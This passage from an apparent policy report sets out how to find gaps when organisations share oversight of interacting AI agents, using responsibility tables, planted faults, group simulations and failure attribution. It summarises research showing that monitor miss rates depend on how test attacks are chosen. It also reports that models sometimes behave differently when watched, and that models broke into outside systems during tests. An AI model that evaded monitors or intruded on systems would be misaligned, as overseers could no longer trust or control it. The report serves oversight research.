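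Britain has mostly left AI to its existing regulators. Its clearest official advice on agents is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The guidance is addressed to organisations and creates no new reporting duty.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is also voluntary but more useful for interactions. Reid and colleagues take two controls for shared environments from it. Participants label each piece of data with its origin and keep the label as agents pass the data on, so that investigators can trace a problem to its source. They also map together which data cross their boundaries. Reid and colleagues still list both the Singaporean and the Five Eyes documents as guidance on single agents.

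### Identifiers for agents

If the wholesaler could see that both bidders were software and knew whom to contact, it could at least warn their owners. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes systems that would make this possible. It defines "agent infrastructure" as shared systems outside the agents that link actions to a responsible party, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and undo harm. An agent's identifier could lead to its owner, its certifications and a contact for reporting incidents.

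Parts of this already exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a shop and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase. Technical standards for digital credentials are mature. But these schemes cover only those who join, and one owner can have many accounts. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 90 each.

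The main objection to agent identifiers is privacy, because an identifier that an agent displays everywhere lets others track its owner. A credential can partly solve this by proving that an accountable owner exists while revealing the owner's name only to an investigator. Credentials are also hard to withdraw. Current decentralised systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which works poorly for agents that run for months.

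### Logs that fit together

Two companies' logs are of limited use together if they record different things. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant cryptographically sign its own part of a shared record, so that later changes are detectable. A signature commits the company to its account of an action but does not prove that the action happened.

Monitoring across organisations remains mostly a proposal. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has been developing conventions for agents. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google each offer their own frameworks for building agents, and differences between those frameworks could prevent records from being combined.

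Cost is probably the biggest obstacle, since every company would have to change its systems before anyone benefited. Even with a common format, companies may use the same word differently. One firm's "deadline" may be when goods leave the warehouse and another's when they arrive. A central store of many companies' logs would also attract thieves, which is a reason to leave the logs with their owners and combine them only for an investigation.

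### Sharing warnings between companies

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This kind of agreement works better for flaws in a model than for accidents between customers' agents, because the model's developer may know little about those accidents.

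The main objection to sharing evidence between organisations is that it could break competition law. US authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. The heat pump case is harder because the evidence is prices. If the two building firms showed each other their planned offers to avoid a bidding war, they might be rigging the purchase.

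A neutral party can reduce this risk by collecting the figures and returning only a warning. Reid and colleagues mention a similar 2025 trial by Swift, the payment-messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

### Investigating together

OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated alone for days before they connected their investigations by comparing notes. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants in a shared environment agree on a response plan before anything goes wrong. The plan could specify who leads, which logs each company must preserve and how quickly each must answer questions.

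Companies have made few such plans public, and their lawyers may resist them because evidence that a company hands over could later support a claim against it, and logs can expose passwords or customers' data. Public authorities can compel unwilling companies to cooperate. The AI Act lets national authorities propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in several countries, with the AI Office coordinating. That would not help with the heat pumps, which involve no high-risk system.

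### One authority or several

The case for a single authority is that it would receive every report, could demand every log and would have no excuse to wait for another regulator. In 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced AI models. The same reasoning applies to interactions between agents, though their proposal didn't address these. The EU has partly adopted this approach by giving the AI Office sole authority over some systems.

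Banking offers only limited support for putting one authority in charge. After BCCI collapsed, supervisors made one home authority responsible for each international banking group. A banking group has a parent company, so supervisors can decide which of them should lead. Two firms whose agents meet in a market have no common parent, and a new authority would need powers over almost every business that uses an agent.

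Baronchelli prefers several institutions with different powers, as markets already have. He doubts that a single sovereign will emerge and expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He would judge any arrangement by whether a person harmed by many agents together can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

Specialist regulators would understand most of these harms better than a general AI regulator. A competition authority knows how to judge a price rise, and an energy regulator knows how a power network fails. But with several regulators, each may assume that a new kind of harm is another's responsibility. A modest compromise would be one office that receives all reports of harm between different organisations' agents and must name a lead authority for each report. This office would need much less expertise than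 a single regulator, though it could still choose the wrong authority or act too slowly.

Changing who is liable could reduce the need for any authority to find the culprit. Interviewed in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List notes that a corporation can be liable even when no individual in it is, and he sees this as a possible template for AI. But List counts a group as an agent only if it has goals, some representation of its surroundings and the ability to act on both. The two purchasing agents have opposing goals and no organisation, so they resemble his example of a crowd more than a company. Someone would still have to decide how the firms, their suppliers and the wholesaler should share the loss.

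Victims may also fail to complain because they don't know they have lost anything. Baronchelli describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with a stronger model as the agent and $38 with a weaker one. Yet people with weaker agents rated their deals almost as fair as people with stronger ones did. The building firms might likewise accept €4,000 as the market price, and an authority that waited for complaints would then never hear of the case. The AI Office can investigate without a complaint, but only suspected breaches of the AI Act, which don't include overpaying for a heat pump.

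## How can a division of oversight be tested for gaps?

A company can test its division of oversight by listing who watches what, by planting harmless faults, and by running whole groups of agents under observation. The list takes only staff time, but it describes only how oversight is supposed to work. Planted faults take more preparation and show whether anyone responds. Group evaluations take the most resources but have the best chance of finding harms that nobody had thought of. Tracing a real failure to its cause is harder still. Even with complete records, the best automatic method in a recent comparison found the decisive step only a little more than half the time.

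### A table of who sees, judges and stops

The easiest test is a table with a row for each shared resource, each channel between agents and each type of harm. In each row, the company writes down who sees the relevant activity, who judges whether it is harmful, and who can stop it. The table below covers the database that ten monitored teams and one unmonitored team share, which can serve 100 requests a second. A dash marks an empty cell.

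| What could go wrong | Who sees it | Who judges it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitored team sends too much | That team's monitor | That team's overseer | That team's overseer |
| The eleventh team sends too much | — | — | The eleventh team |
| The ten teams together send too much | Ten monitors, one team's share each | — | Each overseer, for one team |
| The database replies slowly | A technician | The technician | — |
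| Two agents make conflicting changes to a customer's record | Two monitors, one change each | — | The technician |
| Agents spread bad advice through a shared folder of tips | — | — | The IT department |

An empty cell in the first column indicates a coverage gap. For example, no monitor receives the eleventh team's requests or reads the shared folder. If a row's first cell names several monitors and its second is empty, the evidence is probably split among them, as with the total load, which nobody adds up. An empty last cell indicates a responsibility gap, as with the slow replies, which the technician can see but not stop.

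When the second cell is empty, the company should also check whether any one monitor's view would have been enough to detect the harm. If so, the company can fix the gap by making someone responsible for judging what that monitor sees, without combining views from different monitors.

A row with every cell filled can still leave a gap in oversight if the people it names don't talk to each other, as happened when OpenAI repaired its package store in July 2026. The company should therefore also record how a warning gets from one person to the next, and whose order takes priority if two people can give one.

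The hardest part is thinking of the rows. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing groups of agents in companies, provides a useful starting list of 13 risks. Each risk pairs something agents do with something that must stay true while they do it. For example, when several agents repeat a small permitted action, the company-wide limit must still hold. When one agent summarises a decision for another, a proposal must not turn into an approval. When an agent asks a more privileged agent for data, the original requester's permissions must still apply.

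The table still contains only what people know or believe, and a name in a cell doesn't prove that the person would notice anything.

### Planting a harmless fault

To find out whether anyone would notice, the company can cause a harmless fault on purpose. Suppose each of the ten teams normally sends 8 requests a second, 80 in total, and each team's monitor raises an alarm above 20. The company temporarily adds capacity so that the database keeps working, but leaves the official limit at 100. It then adds 30 dummy requests a second in one of two ways:

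- **Inside one scope.** One team's test program sends all 30, so that team's traffic rises to 38 and its monitor should raise an alarm.
- **Across boundaries.** A test program in each team sends 3, so every team's traffic rises to 11 and no team's monitor has a reason to react.

The total is 110 in both cases. If staff miss both faults, the monitoring is poor regardless of how oversight is divided. If they catch the first and miss the second, the division is the likely cause.

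The company should measure how many faults staff detect, how long detection takes, and how long it takes for someone to act. A long delay between detection and action, such as the five and a half hours at OpenAI on 19 July, suggests a responsibility gap. Missed faults have no detection time, so an average that leaves them out is misleading. If staff catch five faults within two minutes and never notice another five, a reported detection time of under two minutes covers only half of the trials.

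The company also needs to count false alarms on ordinary days.

### How many trials are enough

A perfect score leaves more doubt than people might expect. If staff miss a share p of faults and the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true miss rate is 5%, the chance of missing none of 59 planted faults is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%. A company that plants 59 faults and misses none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that its miss rate is at most about 5%. With one miss, it would need 93 trials to support the same claim. To show that the miss rate is at most 1%, it would need 299 trials without a miss.

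Comparing the two kinds of fault can take fewer trials if the boundary makes a large difference. Suppose staff catch 19 of 20 faults inside one scope and 12 of 20 that cross boundaries. If the boundary had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time.

These calculations assume independent trials. If the company plants 59 overloads in one afternoon, the same people are on duty and soon expect the next one, so the result is much weaker evidence than 59 trials spread over different weeks, teams and times of day.

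A larger problem is that planted faults cover only the harms that someone has imagined. The choice of faults can matter more than their number. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of invented examples of harmful conduct, depending on how the researchers generated them. That monitor would have an 89% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss if the trials used the easiest examples, and almost no chance if they used the hardest. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that invented examples represent what agents do in real use. Random audits help because they sample real work, which can include harms nobody thought to plant.

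### Running a whole group of agents

The most expensive test is to run a group of agents and record everything they do, as Vaid did for copied cheating and Anthropic did for overloaded job queues. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing this in stages. This earlier guide, by the team behind the Australian report on multi-agent systems, advises companies to begin with simulations, let the agents affect real work only gradually, and compare the simulated results with what they then observe.

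Ma and colleagues built five small simulated workplaces and ran each with ten language models from seven vendors. Of the 1,158 runs, 138 were for side experiments. In the rest, groups often broke a company rule.

| Rule | How the group broke it | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total compensation for one customer stays under a cap | Payments within each agent's own limit together exceeded the cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
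| Restricted data goes only to people allowed to see it | An agent with wide access gave the data to a colleague's agent, which passed it on | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| A contract goes to the reviewer who has the relevant policy | The group sent it to another reviewer | 149 of 240 (62%) |
| An email to a customer gives a discount's true status | The email was wrong about whether the discount had been approved or submitted | 38 of 150 (25%) |
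| An incident report names the right cause | The report repeated a powerful manager's false claim that a supplier was to blame | 24 of 120 (20%) |

The compensation cap is the closest of these to a true interaction harm, because every payment was within the paying agent's limit. But the agents could look up earlier payments, and they did so less often under pressure to perform. A strict monitor might have flagged an agent that skipped this check. The simulated customer was also trying to get as much money as possible. The agent that disclosed the restricted data could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs. A good monitor of that agent alone could have caught the mistake.

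No model was the safest on all five rules. A model that stays within spending limits may not protect restricted data, so a company has to test each rule separately.

### An auditor that reads everything

Ma and colleagues then gave a language model the complete records of 100 runs without telling it what to look for. In 44 of the runs, the group had broken the rule that the simulation was designed to test, and the model found all 44. By the same calculation as for planted faults, that result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 6.6%. Another model, Grok 4.20, found only 18 with identical instructions.

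The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 other runs. Some of these may be real problems of a different kind, so 33 of 56 is not a false-alarm rate, but a person would have to check each report. The required format made checking easier because the auditor had to cite the steps behind each finding. Of its 81 findings, 80 cited steps that existed, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote free text.

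Because the auditor read the whole record, the experiment doesn't measure how many harms a company would miss by dividing the record among monitors. A company could measure this by cutting its own records into the pieces its monitors normally receive, having the same model read each piece separately and each record whole, and comparing the harms found. Any harm found only in the whole record would be evidence of a gap between monitors.

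The last part of the experiment tested repairs. One agent changed the rules of each workplace, for example by attaching the requester's permissions to every request for data, and another agent reviewed the change. The original failure recurred in 3 of 100 new runs (20 per workplace), and all three failures were emails about discounts. This is encouraging, but all 100 runs used one model, and a workplace with no failures in 20 runs could still have a failure rate of up to 14%. New audits also reported 30 other problems, which is a reason to examine the whole group again after each repair.

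### How far one error spreads

A group evaluation can also measure how far an error travels. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, ran a simulated financial service with seven specialist agents twice for each request, once normally and once with an error that they had introduced. Both runs started from the same data. For each agent, they scored how far its numbers, wording and decisions departed from the normal run, and then calculated

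amplification = departure summed over all agents ÷ departure summed over the altered agents

When one specialist agent had an error and there were no defences, the departure averaged 0.22 for that agent and 0.87 for all agents together. The amplification averaged 3.91. A monitor assigned only to the altered agent could therefore have observed about a quarter of the total departure.

In the other three kinds of test, where the error affected several agents, came from shared information or appeared after a delay, the amplification was only about 1.5 to 1.6. The total departure was larger in these tests, between 1.09 and 1.20, but more of it counted as local, which lowers the ratio. A company that uses this measure should therefore report the total as well.

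The best defence compared each agent's finished work with its task and the data it had retrieved. When several agents relied on the same false information, it lowered the total departure from 1.20 to 0.86. However, the share of ordinary requests the system handled without wrongly blocking them fell from 97% to 67%.

Rahman and colleagues used invented data and an old model, GPT-4o mini, so current systems may give quite different figures. A language model's wording also varies from run to run, which can add to the measured departure even where the error had no effect. The method needs every agent's record, so companies whose agents interact in a market could use it only if they agreed to a joint test.

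### Noticing the decisive error in time

Finding a mistake after the run is too late to prevent the harm. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor a group of agents during the run. After each step, the model reads everything so far and either lets the group continue or raises an alarm. It looks for the decisive error, roughly the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the failed run succeed.

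The main score runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a monitor's alarms identify exactly the right step and falls when the monitor misses errors or raises misplaced alarms. The small model scored 66.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the five commercial models compared, scored 46.6.

The difference in false alarms matters more in practice. The small model found the right step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised a false alarm in 43.2% of sound ones. Few companies would keep using a monitor that interrupted so many sound runs.

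These results probably overstate the small model's ability, since its training examples came from the same collection as the test. It also led on an outside benchmark, finding the right step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. But it scored above 77 on mathematics and programming and only 48.7 on open-ended tasks such as web research, which are closer to the work of most office agents. The comparison did not include the strongest commercial models.

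### What group tests leave out

Test groups are much smaller than the largest swarms. The compensation workplace had six roles and the financial service had seven agents, while Anthropic has run 1,000 agents together. Some harms appear only when a group exceeds a certain size. Seven agents that each send one request a second use 7% of the database's capacity, but 150 of them overload it.

A test may also change the behaviour it measures. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. Good behaviour in a simulation is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

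### Tracing the cause afterwards

When a group of agents fails in real use, someone has to work out why, which researchers call failure attribution. They test automatic methods for doing this on failed runs in which the responsible agent and the decisive step are already known. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, because an agent may act many times and a method that picks any of its steps still identifies the right agent.

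Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs from five collections. Their own method did best on average, correctly identifying 66.8% of the agents and 57.6% of the steps at fault. It found 80.9% of the steps in the largest collection, where researchers had inserted the errors, but only 31.0% in hand-built systems that had failed by themselves. The second figure is probably the better guide to real accidents, because their errors are not inserted deliberately.

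Longer records make the task harder. In the largest collection, accuracy fell from 78.8% for runs with four to seven agent steps to 56.1% for longer runs. A real swarm's record may contain many thousands of steps.

All these figures come from complete records in a single sequence. Accuracy would probably be lower if the record were spread over several companies' logs. Guo and colleagues' method gains much of its advantage by checking how an agent uses what it receives from another. In one of their examples, a program correctly finds that, of all American presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. An investigator with only the last agent's log would find that it had passed on what it was told. To locate the misreading, the investigator needs both the program's output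 and the next agent's message, which might be in different companies' logs.

Investigators can also overlook whole sets of records, even inside one company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, which staff discovered only while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

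Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the search, because a method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The first search failed because it left out records, so an investigation should begin by listing every log that might matter. The responsibility table can supply part of that list.

Some harms, such as the original database failure, have no decisive step. If any one team had sent nothing, the other nine would still have overloaded the database. A method that must attribute the failure to one agent would pick a team more or less at random.

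The company can still repair the system without settling who was to blame. It needs to know which limit failed, and a cap on the total prevents the next overload regardless of which team contributed most to the last one. But separate companies that have to share the cost of an accident must divide the blame, and a method that identifies only one agent can't do that.
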